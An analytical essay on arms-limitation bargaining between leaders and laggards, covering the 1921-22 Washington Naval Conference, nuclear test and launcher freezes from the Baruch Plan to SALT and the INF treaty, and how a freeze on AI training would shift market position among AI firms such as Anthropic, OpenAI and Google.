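Japan would also abandon eight ships it had planned but not begun to build. The United States had already spent more than $330 million on the 15 ships it was offering to destroy.

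In his speech, Hughes ruled out stopping only after the United States had finished its 1916 programme, though that proposal would have been much easier to make at home. He argued that if the present construction went forward, other countries would build ships to rival the new ones, and those would lead to still others. He also said that no country should have to make the sacrifice alone.

Because Hughes had kept the plan secret, the other delegations had no counter-proposal ready, and they had to respond in front of a public that liked the plan. Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation, accepted it in spirit and principle three days later. Buckley thinks the publicity made it difficult, though not impossible, for Britain and Japan to reject the plan outright.

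### What counted as existing strength

Hughes proposed using each navy's existing strength as the starting point for the ratios, rather than what each country thought it needed. Britain could make a case from its sea routes, Japan from the danger of an American attack, and the United States from its two coasts, and Hughes saw no way of choosing between them. He said that one nation was as free to compete as another, and that each could find grounds for its programme.

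However, his definition included "the extent of construction already effected" on unfinished ships, so a navy got partial credit for a half-built battleship. This made a large difference to the result. The next table shows Hughes's tonnages under different counting rules, in thousands of tons.

| What is counted | United States | Britain | Japan | Japan as a share of the US total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
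| Ships in service | 728 | 1,016 | 460 | 63% |
| The same, plus half of the ships being built | 1,037 | 1,016 | 604 | 58% |
| The same, plus all the new ships | 1,346 | 1,188 | 749 | 56% |
| Ships to keep under the proposal | 501 | 604 | 300 | 60% |

(The British figures are slightly too high, because Britain had already disposed of some of its older ships. Half credit is an illustration. The actual work done varied from ship to ship.)

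Britain was nearly 40 percent ahead of the United States in finished ships, and had no reason to accept equality if only those counted. Giving credit for work in progress erased that lead, because the United States had a great deal under construction and Britain had not yet begun its four new battlecruisers. By this measure, the two navies were equal if the unfinished American ships were on average about 47 percent complete.

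Japan lost a little by the same rule, because it had seven new ships in Hughes's count and the Americans had 15 of about the same average size. The battleship *Mutsu* was especially contentious. Hughes listed it as launched but unfinished, while the Japanese considered it complete. Counting its 33,800 tons as finished, and leaving out all other work in progress, would have raised Japan from 63 to 68 percent of the American total, close to what the Japanese navy wanted.

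### Why Japan wanted 70 percent

The Japanese navy had held since 1907 that it needed a fleet 70 percent as strong as the American one. Its planners expected the Americans to cross the Pacific and attack, and they assumed that an attacking fleet needed to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. By that rule, an American attack should fail if Japan had 70 percent, since the American fleet would be only 43 percent stronger, but succeed if Japan had 60 percent, since it would then be 67 percent stronger.

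Asada describes the 70 percent ratio as meant to be too small for attack but large enough for defence. War games and exercises made it an article of faith. In July 1921 a special navy committee resolved that Japan "absolutely requires" 70 percent or more.

American planners agreed with this calculation. In October 1920 Japan obtained a copy of a confidential American plan for an offensive across the Pacific. The Japanese naval staff concluded from this and other intelligence that the Americans also believed they needed a three-to-two advantage. Officers on both sides had learned strategy from the same American writer, Alfred Thayer Mahan. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the chief naval expert in the Japanese delegation and no relation of the minister, thought the dispute followed from this agreement, because each side wanted the ratio that would let it win the same battle.

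Better information about each other's intentions would not have settled such a dispute. If 67 percent was the dividing line, any ratio that made Japan safe from an American attack also prevented the American navy from carrying out its plan. American diplomats later defended the treaty by arguing that equal fleets did not provide equal security. In a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State, they said that security required each country to be superior in its own waters, which depended on much more than ships.

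Kato Kanji also argued that the United States could manage with a small peacetime fleet because it had enough industry to build up its forces quickly once a war began. Japan lacked that capacity and therefore needed more ships in peacetime. He also held that Japan, as a sovereign nation, was entitled to full equality, so 70 percent was already a concession.

The navy minister, who led the delegation, drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial strength. He thought that if the next war was a long contest of national resources, Japan would lose it with either a 60 or a 70 percent ratio. He considered avoiding war with the United States "the essence of national defence". An agreement would also limit the American fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* points out, and Japan could not have done that by building more ships.

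### The *Mutsu* and the Pacific islands

Japan asked for 70 percent and settled for 60 in exchange for two concessions. The first let it keep the *Mutsu*, the newest ship in its fleet, which the Japanese had paid for partly through public collections. Hughes's plan would have had Japan scrap the *Mutsu* and keep the *Settsu*, an older and much smaller battleship, but Japan insisted on giving up the *Settsu* instead.

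The United States and Britain wanted something in return for the exception made for one Japanese ship, so the exception led to four more new ships in their navies. Under Article II of the treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the United States could finish two *West Virginia*-class battleships and would then dispose of two older ones, the *North Dakota* and the *Delaware*. Britain could build two new battleships of up to 35,000 tons each and would then dispose of four older ones.

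The long-term limits rose by 5 percent to make room. A report by New Zealand's delegate, held by the National Library of New Zealand, gives the final limits, and the treaty's lists of ships give the tonnage each navy would hold after the exchanges:

| | Tonnage after the exchanges | Limit once replacement began | Limit as a share of the US limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 100% |
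| Britain | 558,950 | 525,000 | 100% |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 60% |
| France | 221,170 | 175,000 | 33% |
| Italy | 182,800 | 175,000 | 33% |

The negotiators had preserved the ratio by allowing everyone a larger fleet. This is a tempting way to settle a dispute over shares, but it makes the limits less useful. In this case, the combined limit for the three largest navies rose only from 1.3 million tons to 1.365 million. In the short run Japan didn't keep its 60 percent, because its fleet would be 57 percent of the American fleet once the United States had finished its two extra battleships.

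The other concession was Article XIX, which froze fortifications and naval bases in much of the Pacific at their existing strength. It covered the Philippines and Guam for the United States, Hong Kong for Britain, and Formosa and several smaller island groups for Japan. It did not cover Hawaii or Singapore.

Kato Tomosaburo cared more about Article XIX's limits on Pacific bases than about the ratio. Without strong bases in the Philippines or Guam, an American fleet that crossed the Pacific would be far from fuel and repairs when it met the Japanese. The navy's demand for 70 percent assumed that the Americans could bring their whole strength to a battle near Japan. Article XIX made that far harder, and Asada thinks the treaty left neither navy able to mount an offensive across the Pacific.

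The concession also required little of the Americans, who probably would not have fortified the islands anyway. Buckley writes that the Harding administration had already concluded that Congress would not pay both to complete the fleet and to fortify the islands. Article XIX was therefore a side payment worth far more to Japan than what the United States gave up, and it may have done more than the *Mutsu* to bring 60 percent inside Japan's acceptance range.

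### What the codebreakers knew

The American negotiators knew the lowest ratio Japan would accept. A codebreaking office run by Herbert Yardley and funded by the State Department and the army was reading the telegrams between Tokyo and its delegation. According to the U.S. Army, Yardley's staff deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months.

Yardley printed the most important of these messages in his 1931 memoir. On 28 November 1921, Tokyo told its delegates to avoid a clash with Britain and especially the United States. If they couldn't get 70 percent, they should try for 65. If they had to accept 60, they should obtain a guarantee that Pacific defences would at least stay as they were. The message therefore contained Japan's minimum and its condition for accepting that minimum, and the final agreement matched both.

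A negotiator who has read such a message has no reason to offer 65 percent. The other side can't bluff, and the party with the information gets the whole disputed amount. In this case that was 10 percent of 525,000 tons, or 52,500 tons, equal to one and a half battleships of the largest permitted size.

The effect of the decoded messages on the outcome is less clear. The U.S. Department of Defense's *United States Cryptologic History* says they helped the Americans force Japan down to 60 percent, but adds that the result might have been the same without them. Britain and the United States both wanted 60 percent and were in a strong position, and the *New York Times* had guessed Japan's minimum. According to Asada, Kato Tomosaburo decided as soon as he heard Hughes's speech that Japan had to accept the American plan. The messages probably did less to change Japan's decision than to keep the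 Americans from compromising unnecessarily at 65 percent.

The winners also differed in what they could learn from codebreaking. Yardley had little success with secret British codes. British codebreakers could read the main codes of both Japan and the United States, but the conference was in Washington, and the important Japanese telegrams travelled over cables that Britain couldn't tap. Hughes had formulated American policy at home, so he didn't need to telegraph it abroad. According to the U.S. Department of Defense history, codebreaking had no effect on the main naval issues between Britain and the United States.

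### France, Italy and the ships without limits

Hughes left France and Italy out of his opening plan. He said the war had affected their navies in unusual ways and the conference could deal with them later. When it did, he offered each 175,000 tons. France was offended at getting so much less than Britain and the United States.

France accepted the figure for capital ships on condition that the number of smaller warships, which it described as defensive, would not be limited. Hughes had wanted to apply the 60 percent ratio to these ships too. Under his plan, the United States and Britain would each have had 450,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, and Japan 270,000 and 54,000 tons. France's condition removed these limits. Apart from capital ships, only aircraft carriers remained limited, at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 tons for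 Japan.

Britain then refused to limit its cruisers, which it needed to protect merchant ships from submarines. According to the New Zealand delegate's report, the British announced this after failing to get submarines abolished. Buckley suspects that Britain would have blocked the limits on smaller ships anyway, because it wanted more cruisers, and that France spared it the embarrassment of doing so.

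France was allowed only a third of the American tonnage in capital ships, but it changed the agreement more than Japan did. Japan demanded a larger share, which affected only its own share, while France refused a limit on submarines, which gave the other countries a reason to keep building cruisers.

The restrictions therefore shifted competition to other ships. A race in cruisers began. Ernest May, in his foreword to Goldstein and Maurer, recalls the political scientist Hedley Bull's observation that limits on big-gun ships had encouraged work on submarines and aircraft carriers. The treaty also did not prevent the reuse of banned ships, and the United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the aircraft carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga*.

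### Why the two strongest navies accepted equality

Equality with the United States was a concession in principle for Britain, which had been the leading naval power for generations. The Spectator (1921) reported that Balfour reminded the conference that the British Empire, unlike the "self-sufficient" United States, depended entirely on sea communications. But the alternative to equality was a race Britain might lose. In a few years the Americans would have had a much newer fleet, and Britain would have had to build expensive ships during a financial crisis to match it.

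The treaty would also leave Britain's fleet 6 percent larger than the American one after the exchanges, and the limits would make the two equal only as both countries replaced their ships. The U.S. Department of Defense history reports that the British and American navies agreed in private that the treaty left Britain notably stronger at sea.

The American decision seems harder to explain, because the United States was richer than either rival and was building the most ships. Buckley considers five courses open to the Harding administration, one of which was to wait. If the United States had finished its ships and called a conference in, say, 1926, it could have bargained from a stronger position and avoided the later complaint that it gave up too much. But few people in 1921 would have supported building an expensive fleet in order to scrap it.

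The American lead depended on Congress paying for it. The public wanted lower taxes, Senator William Borah was calling for a 50 percent cut in the three naval building programmes, and Congress was more interested in reducing the national debt than in battleships. Buckley reports serious doubts within the administration that Congress would pay to finish the 15 ships, let alone the smaller vessels needed to support them. He credits Hughes with getting a better ratio by not building the ships than the United States would probably have achieved by building them.

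Later events support this judgement. The treaty let the United States build as many cruisers as it liked, and three successive administrations did not build up to the limits that did apply. The navy received about $350 million a year in the 1920s, and Buckley thinks the country could have afforded at least another $100 million. Neither the presidents nor the public wanted to spend more on ships.

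Besides limits on tonnage, the administration wanted to end the alliance between Britain and Japan, which dated from 1902 and was due for renewal in 1921. The Americans believed that Japan used it to expand in Asia with British support, and Canada, which feared a quarrel with the United States, was pressing Britain to end it. At Washington, the United States, Britain, Japan and France signed a treaty that replaced the alliance with a promise to consult one another. Senator Henry Cabot Lodge, one of the American delegates, scheduled the Senate's vote on this treaty before its vote on the naval treaty and said that this one had to pass first.

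Japan made other concessions around the conference. It joined a nine-power treaty on equal access to trade with China, agreed to return political control of the province of Shantung to China, and promised to withdraw its troops from Siberia. The tonnage limits are an incomplete record of what each country gave up for the agreement, because several of Japan's largest concessions were on land.

### Did Japan gain or lose?

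The U.S. Department of Defense history argues that Japan did better in naval matters than either Britain or the United States. Japan was the weakest of the three and would have fallen far behind if the race had continued, so the agreement left it in a better position than it could have built for itself. According to the history, Japan's real sacrifice was in Asia, and the United States gave up the most ships.

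An estimate by Buckley suggests the opposite. If all three countries had completed their original programmes, the American, British and Japanese fleets of 1928 would have been in a ratio of about 10 to 11 to 9. Japan would have had 90 percent of the American tonnage, so settling for 60 percent would have been a heavy loss.

The disagreement is about which country would have stopped paying for new ships first. By Hughes's tonnage figures, if every ship he counted had been finished and no older ship retired, Japan would have had 56 percent of the American total. If Japan had finished its seven new ships while Congress abandoned all 15 of the American ones, Japan would have been slightly ahead, at 103 percent. Without the treaty, Japan's tonnage relative to America's could therefore have been anywhere from a little below the treaty ratio to slightly above equality.

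The high figures assume that Japan could have found the money. Kato Tomosaburo, the person best placed to know, didn't believe it could, and thought a continued race meant financial ruin. The 90 percent estimate also assumes that Japan would complete a programme that its own designer had come to regard as a paper plan. But the low figure assumes that Congress would have been willing to fund the American programme, which was also unlikely. With both countries reluctant to pay, a race might have left Japan near the 63 percent it already had in finished ships, or somewhat above it.

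If so, Japan gave up a few percentage points under the treaty and saved a great deal of money. It also gained the ban on Pacific bases, which it could not have obtained by building ships. Japan probably gained overall, though the case is weaker if one gives much weight to its concessions in Asia, which are hard to compare with battleships.

One argument that Japan gained is that it scrapped far fewer ships than the others. This is true in absolute terms. The U.S. Department of Defense history says it is also true in relative terms, but that is doubtful. Under Hughes's proposal, Japan would have lost 60 percent of the tonnage it had built or was building, compared with 63 percent for the United States and 49 percent for Britain.

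American thrift gave Japan a further advantage. During the 1920s, Britain and Japan built the smaller ships that the treaty allowed, while the United States largely did not. The same history estimates that the ratio of actual British, American and Japanese strength moved from 5-5-3 to nearly 5-4-3. That put Japan at about 75 percent of American strength, more than it had asked for in 1921, so a party that accepts a low limit can still do well if its rival builds less than it is allowed.

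### The two Katos

Naval professionals in all the signatory countries disliked the treaty, but Asada finds that resentment was greatest in Japan, where the 60 percent ratio contradicted what the navy had taught since 1907.

Prime Minister Hara Kei had chosen the navy minister, Kato Tomosaburo, to lead the delegation because he thought nobody else could restrain the navy. Kato Tomosaburo ignored the resolution demanding 70 percent. When Kato Kanji protested in Washington, the navy minister argued with him, then overruled him. Without telling the minister, Kato Kanji ordered the telegraph officer to send a dissenting message directly to the naval staff in Tokyo.

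The minister had expected such dissent. He was already communicating privately with his deputy in Tokyo through one trusted aide, and had the approval of the government and of Admiral Togo, the hero of the war with Russia. The dissent had no effect. On the day Japan accepted the ratio, witnesses saw Kato Kanji in tears, shouting, "As far as I am concerned, war with America starts now."

Kato Tomosaburo had won by giving his subordinates orders in a navy that normally worked by consensus, and few of his opponents had changed their minds. He knew his victory was fragile. During the conference he began to consider allowing civilians to serve as navy minister and placing the naval staff firmly under the minister's control. He became prime minister in June 1922, but he had cancer and died in August 1923 without achieving either reform.

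By then his opponent, Kato Kanji, was vice-chief of the naval staff. Kato Kanji's views dominated the new national defence policy of February 1923. It named the United States as the main hypothetical enemy of both the army and the navy, and predicted a clash sooner or later. The naval staff had agreed the text with the army before showing it to the dying prime minister, who reluctantly consented.

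The treaty also brought the opposition new supporters. Smaller fleets needed fewer officers, and the class that entered the Naval Academy in 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one. Asada writes that the personnel cuts demoralised the navy more than the loss of the ships did. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination of a prime minister in May 1932 came from the classes most affected by the cuts.

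Supporters of the treaty remained in the Navy Ministry, while its opponents gathered in the naval staff. In 1923 a navy committee studied the "lessons" of Washington for the next conference. It concluded that Japan had prepared badly and must agree its terms with the other powers in advance and win public support for its delegates. The committee also expected the Americans to demand the same 60 percent ratio for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and absolutely opposed accepting it. The two factions fought openly over that demand at the London conference of 1930, and Japan left the treaty system in the mid-1930s.

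## Nuclear freezes: who proposed them and when the other side agreed

Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 partly because it couldn't afford to catch up. The Soviet Union had no atomic weapons in 1946, so it was further behind than Japan had been in battleships. But it was already building a bomb, and it refused an American offer to put atomic energy under international control. Rival powers later agreed to stop testing warheads and adding missile launchers. France and China agreed to stop testing after they had carried out the tests they still wanted, and the United States and the Soviet Union froze their launchers when each was ahead in something.

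### An offer to disarm last

Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the American plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own or manage every atomic activity dangerous to world security, and license and inspect the rest. Under the plan, no country would have been able to use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for a violation.

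The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the authority its knowledge only once the controls were working and the penalties were in place. But one of the authority's first tasks would be to survey the world's uranium and thorium, so other countries would have to open their territory while the United States was still making bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up little in the early stages and lose almost nothing if it abandoned the plan halfway, by which time it would have learned a good deal about Soviet resources.

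The plan also set no timetable for destroying the American bombs. A 1972 congressional study, published by GovInfo, found that during the talks the United States never went beyond a pledge to destroy its stockpile once effective safeguards existed.

American officials had a reason for this order besides wanting to keep their lead. Vannevar Bush, who had run the government's wartime research, pointed out that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home and now depended on the bomb, while the Soviet Union had kept its large armies. Giving up the bomb in one step would have left the Soviet Union militarily superior.

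If the plan had run its full course, the two countries would have ended up much closer in nuclear capability. The report on which Baruch based his proposals called for spreading the authority's plants among many countries, so that no one country would gain an advantage if the system collapsed. Baruch saw a danger in this because a country that seized a plant on its territory might need only 12 months to make a bomb, or less if it had prepared in secret, while one starting from nothing might need several years.

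### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded five days later by proposing the steps in the opposite order. The National Library of New Zealand's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy* reports that his draft treaty outlawed the production and use of atomic weapons. Countries would destroy their stocks within three months and pass laws against violations within six months. Measures to check compliance would come afterwards.

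| | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Survey of raw materials, then controls in stages | Ban on making and using atomic weapons |
| American bombs | Destroyed once controls work, with no date | Destroyed within three months |
| Punishment | Fixed by treaty, with no veto | Left to national laws, and the veto stays |
| Position if the process collapses halfway | The United States still has its bombs | The United States has no bombs, and nobody has inspected the Soviet programme |

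The laggard also proposed an immediate freeze, which would not have required the Soviet Union to give up anything it already had. In Fearon's bargaining model, each side holds out for the version of a deal it prefers, and here each preferred the version in which the other went first.

Smith (1946), the American ambassador in Moscow, called the Soviet proposal "thoroughly disingenuous" in *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Smith) to the Secretary of State* and thought it was meant to draw attention away from inspection. In a February 1947 speech, printed in the UN Security Council's *Security Council Official Records* (1947), Gromyko said the American plan was one-sided and tended to secure a monopoly for one country. He also complained that the plan put off a ban indefinitely by requiring a vast system of controls first.

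Some of the Soviet objections would have applied even if neither country had been ahead. Gromyko called international ownership "thoroughly vicious and unacceptable" because it would let the authority interfere in a country's internal affairs. His colleague Andrei Vyshinsky argued that the authority could paralyse the economic development of many countries, according to a parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand. The Soviet Union could also expect to be outvoted. When the Commission approved a report based on the American plan in December 1946, ten members voted for it, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained.

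Inspectors would also have seen how badly the war had damaged the Soviet Union. The historian Adam Ulam, quoted in the GovInfo study, thought the Soviet government regarded Western ignorance of its weakness as one of its greatest assets. A laggard may therefore object to inspection because inspectors would see how far behind it is, not only because it plans to cheat.

Stalin probably wanted his own bomb whatever the terms. Holloway (2020), in *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, writes that Stalin had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given it up, and that Stalin had understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. The Soviet position softened a little after a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. In November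 1946 Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies. But Soviet diplomats still wanted a ban on atomic weapons first, and would accept only periodic inspections.

American officials disagreed about how long their monopoly would last. In 1945 Bush and James Conant, another science adviser, expected the Soviet Union to need three or four years to build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, thought 20 years more likely. The first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A leader that expects a 20-year monopoly has little reason to improve its offer. But overconfidence can't fully explain the American terms, because Bush, whose forecast proved accurate, was among those who insisted that the United States disarm in stages.

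Zaidi and Dafoe argue that any of several causes would have been enough to make the 1946 negotiations fail. They write that by the middle of that year the American administration had lost any hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, and that the Soviet Union was doing much the same. The episode is therefore weak evidence that a better order of steps would have produced an agreement, but better evidence of what a leader and a laggard each ask for when they want to look reasonable.

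### One last series of tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature on 24 September 1996, prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. It doesn't limit the number of weapons a country may have, and it lets countries keep everything their earlier tests taught them. Those countries had very different amounts of experience:

| Country | Tests before the treaty opened for signature | Most recent test at that time |
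|---|---|---|
| United States | More than 1,000 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
| France | About 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 1 | May 1974 |

The two countries that had tested most were among the first to stop. The American moratorium also stopped Britain's tests, which by then took place in Nevada. France had suspended its tests in 1992, but China had not.

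In May 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed that negotiators should finish a test ban no later than 1996, so China and France knew how long they had left to test. China tested a weapon within days. In June President Jacques Chirac announced that France would carry out up to eight more tests by May 1996 and would then sign the ban.

France carried out six tests despite protests around the Pacific and boycotts of French goods, and stopped after the last one on 27 January 1996. It used the tests to confirm the design of a new warhead for its submarine missiles and to collect data for computer simulations that it planned to use to maintain its weapons and design their replacements without further explosions. It then dismantled its Pacific test site, which it no longer needed.

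China carried out two tests in 1995 and two more in 1996, the last on 29 July, and announced a moratorium the same day. It has published little about the purpose of the tests. Outside analysts generally think China was developing smaller, lighter warheads for road-mobile and submarine-launched missiles, which are harder to destroy in a first strike.

France and China each conducted far fewer nuclear tests than the United States, and China stopped at less than a twentieth of the American total. A nuclear deterrent has to survive an attack and be able to reach its target. Once a country is confident that its weapons can do that, knowing less than its rival about warhead design may matter little. France and China could tolerate the test ban because their last tests gave them enough knowledge for their purposes, even though the United States and Russia stayed far ahead.

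Indian prime minister Jawaharlal Nehru called for a halt to nuclear testing in 1954, and India co-sponsored a UN resolution in favour of a test ban in 1993. But India had stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament while other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons. In June 1996 India announced that it would not sign the test ban as drafted.

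India called the treaty discriminatory because it set no timetable for eliminating nuclear weapons and let countries with large stores of test data keep improving their weapons in laboratories. India also objected that the treaty could not take effect until 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it. India blocked agreement at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3.

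In May 1998 India announced that it had carried out five nuclear tests, and then declared a voluntary moratorium. That September its prime minister, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, told the UN that India did not want to delay the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty's entry into force. India still hadn't obtained the disarmament timetable it had demanded, so the lack of one can't fully explain why it had rejected the treaty in 1996. By 1998 it also had its own test data. But unlike France and China, India didn't sign the treaty after its tests, so its complaint about unequal terms was more than an excuse to finish testing.

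### Unequal launchers in 1972

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the SALT I Interim Agreement in Moscow on 26 May 1972. For five years, neither would begin building new silos for intercontinental missiles. They could add submarine launchers only up to a limit, and partly by retiring older launchers. The Soviet Union kept a large numerical advantage:

| Launchers, including those under construction | United States | Soviet Union |
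|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missiles in submarines | 656 | 740 |
| Total | 1,710 | 2,358 |
| Highest permitted number in submarines | 710 | 950 |

The Soviet launcher total was 38 percent larger than the American one. But the agreement left out bombers, and the United States had about three times as many of them. It also counted launchers rather than warheads. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each hit a different target, and the Soviet Union had not yet tested such a system. As a result, the United States had more than twice as many strategic warheads.

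The freeze also stopped silo construction only in the Soviet Union, which had been building rapidly. The United States had built its last silo in 1967 and had no programme that would add launchers before 1977. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, defended the numbers by comparing them with what the Soviet Union would have had without an agreement.

The Soviet Union gained public acknowledgement that it was at least the equal of the United States, and freedom to develop multiple warheads of its own. On the same day, the two countries signed a treaty limiting missile defences, a field in which Soviet leaders feared American technology. An agreement on launchers alone might have been harder to reach, because the two sides would have had less to trade.

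The American advantage in warheads did not last. The Soviet Union began deploying multiple warheads in the mid-1970s, and its missiles were larger and could carry more of them. The United States had accepted a lower cap on launchers for the length of the agreement in return for a lead in a technology that the Soviet Union soon acquired. In 1974 Kissinger said he wished he had thought harder about what would happen once both sides had multiple warheads.

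Many senators disliked the unequal numbers from the start, with 1,710 for the United States and 2,358 for the Soviet Union. The public could understand that gap more easily than arguments about bombers and warheads. Senator Henry Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it by 56 votes to 35 in September 1972.

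The next agreement, reached at Vladivostok in 1974, set an equal limit of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers for each country. Counting bombers made equal limits easier to agree on, because it raised the American total. When the two countries exchanged figures for the SALT II treaty in 1979, the United States had 2,283 and the Soviet Union 2,504. The treaty would have lowered the limit to 2,250, so the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 and the United States 33. The Senate never voted on it, because President Carter asked for a delay after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

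### The freeze that Reagan refused

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. A mass movement formed around the proposal. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed a weaker version in May 1983, but the Senate voted it down.

President Reagan argued that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. His administration also said that the Soviet Union had modernised its missiles during the 1970s, while the United States was only beginning to replace its own. Supporters of the freeze replied that the two arsenals were roughly equal overall. The Soviet Union led in large land-based missiles, and the United States led in submarine warheads and bombers. These different strengths had made unequal numbers acceptable in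 1972, but ten years later they let both supporters and opponents of the freeze choose the measure that suited their case.

Reagan's argument was strongest in Europe. By 1982 the Soviet Union had about 300 launchers for the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads, and the United States had nothing comparable there. In March of that year the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev offered a freeze that would have preserved this gap. He announced a halt to new SS-20 deployments in the European part of the Soviet Union and invited NATO not to deploy its planned missiles.

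NATO refused and began deploying American missiles in late 1983. In December 1987 Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846.

The side that was behind had declined to stop, built up its forces and then obtained better terms. That result encourages any laggard to wait, but it depended heavily on Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985 and wanted to reduce military spending. Meanwhile, both sides had deployed missiles that could reach their targets within minutes, which made an accidental war more likely.

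### Silos and model weights

Negotiators in 1972 limited launchers because satellites could count them. The agreement didn't state how many land-based missiles each side had, and the commonly used figures were American estimates. AI capability is much harder to measure, because the ranking of models changes with the test and outsiders can't examine unreleased models. Chips and data centres are easier to count, but a limit on them wouldn't cover algorithms, much as the SALT limit on launchers didn't cover warheads.

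AI capability also spreads more easily than nuclear capability did. Soviet spies obtained valuable information from the Manhattan Project, and the physicist Herbert York, quoted in the GovInfo study, noted that doing something a second time is always easier. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, build reactors and make plutonium. Someone who steals a model's weights and has enough chips can use the model at once, and a laggard can copy part of a model's ability through distillation. A laggard in AI might therefore accept a wider gap than a nuclear laggard would, because it could expect some of the leader's existing capability to leak during the freeze. The leader would have more reason to ask for security measures in the agreement.

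France and China could stop testing once they had enough, but it is unclear what would count as enough in AI. An AI firm loses customers if its model is slightly worse than a rival's, and a government may fear that a small lead will grow quickly once AI speeds up research. If no level of capability short of the leader's seems safe or profitable, a last round of training would not satisfy a laggard the way a last round of tests satisfied China.

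## How a training freeze would shift market position among AI firms

If every AI firm stopped training new models but kept selling its existing ones, firms would have to compete on price, on how many users they could reach and serve, and on the products they built around those models. Some firms with weaker models are strong in these areas, so a freeze could change firms' market positions without changing how their models rank.

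### Selling models that no longer improve

Suppose a task costs $2 to run on any model, and the leading model saves the customer $3 more than a laggard's by making fewer mistakes. If the laggard sells at cost, the leader can charge up to $5. A freeze on all training protects this $3 premium, because the laggard can't improve its model. But if a second firm has a model as good as the leader's, the two can undercut each other until the price is close to $2, and customers keep the $3.

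Bellamy's prediction that the firm with the strongest model would dominate is therefore most plausible when one model is clearly the strongest. In late 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were close together, and many customers bought from more than one of them. Ramp, an American corporate card company, tracks its business customers' spending on AI. In October, 44.8 percent of them paid Anthropic and 40.6 percent paid OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that 56.8 percent paid for AI of any kind, so at least half of the paying firms must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

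These customers can switch easily. Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* that moving between models is getting easier, and that businesses negotiating contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are in the stronger bargaining position. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), he found that the average price of a million tokens, the fragments of text firms use to measure usage, fell by 21 percent in October.

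A freeze would probably push prices down further, because chips that had been training models could serve customers instead. If a firm uses half its computing power to improve its models, as Gan assumes, and most of the rest to serve customers, it could handle roughly twice as many requests. Demand might not grow enough to use the added capacity. Token spending on Ramp rose only 1.5 percent across August and September, even though customers used more tokens.

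Better products could create some of the missing demand. Customer support grew from 0.8 percent of AI spending on Ramp in June to 13.3 percent in October, as firms built chatbots on existing models. But support departments often choose cheap models, so such growth would help the laggards at least as much as the leaders.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Anthropic would keep one of the best models but lose much of the growth its investors have paid for. Its revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue alone at $16.8 billion. About 80 percent of first-half revenue came from customers who paid by usage, so a fall in token prices would quickly affect Anthropic's revenue.

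Anthropic has also made spending commitments on the assumption that it will keep growing. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* cites a tally of up to $807 billion in agreements for computing power, chips and data centres over the coming decade, some of them conditional. Spread evenly, that would be about $81 billion a year, compared with annual revenue of about $67 billion at the third-quarter rate. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, which could cover a shortfall for some time but not for ten years.

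Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI, with a warning that the company would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. A freeze would remove that danger, since the rivals couldn't do it either, but it would also block the plan. Karpf notes that Anthropic told investors its potential market is $30 trillion, but it's hard to see how the models of 2026 could reach most of that. A freeze may suit Anthropic as a competitor but disappoint investors who bought its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion.

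OpenAI has more to gain from lower costs. Its operating loss last quarter was about $13.5 billion including share-based pay, against $567 million for Anthropic, according to the Financial Times' figures in Freedom Bunker. Most of its 1.2 billion weekly users would also have little reason to leave if no competitor were releasing a better model. But OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion next year, three times its forecast for 2026. Tripling revenue with the same models while prices fall would be very difficult.

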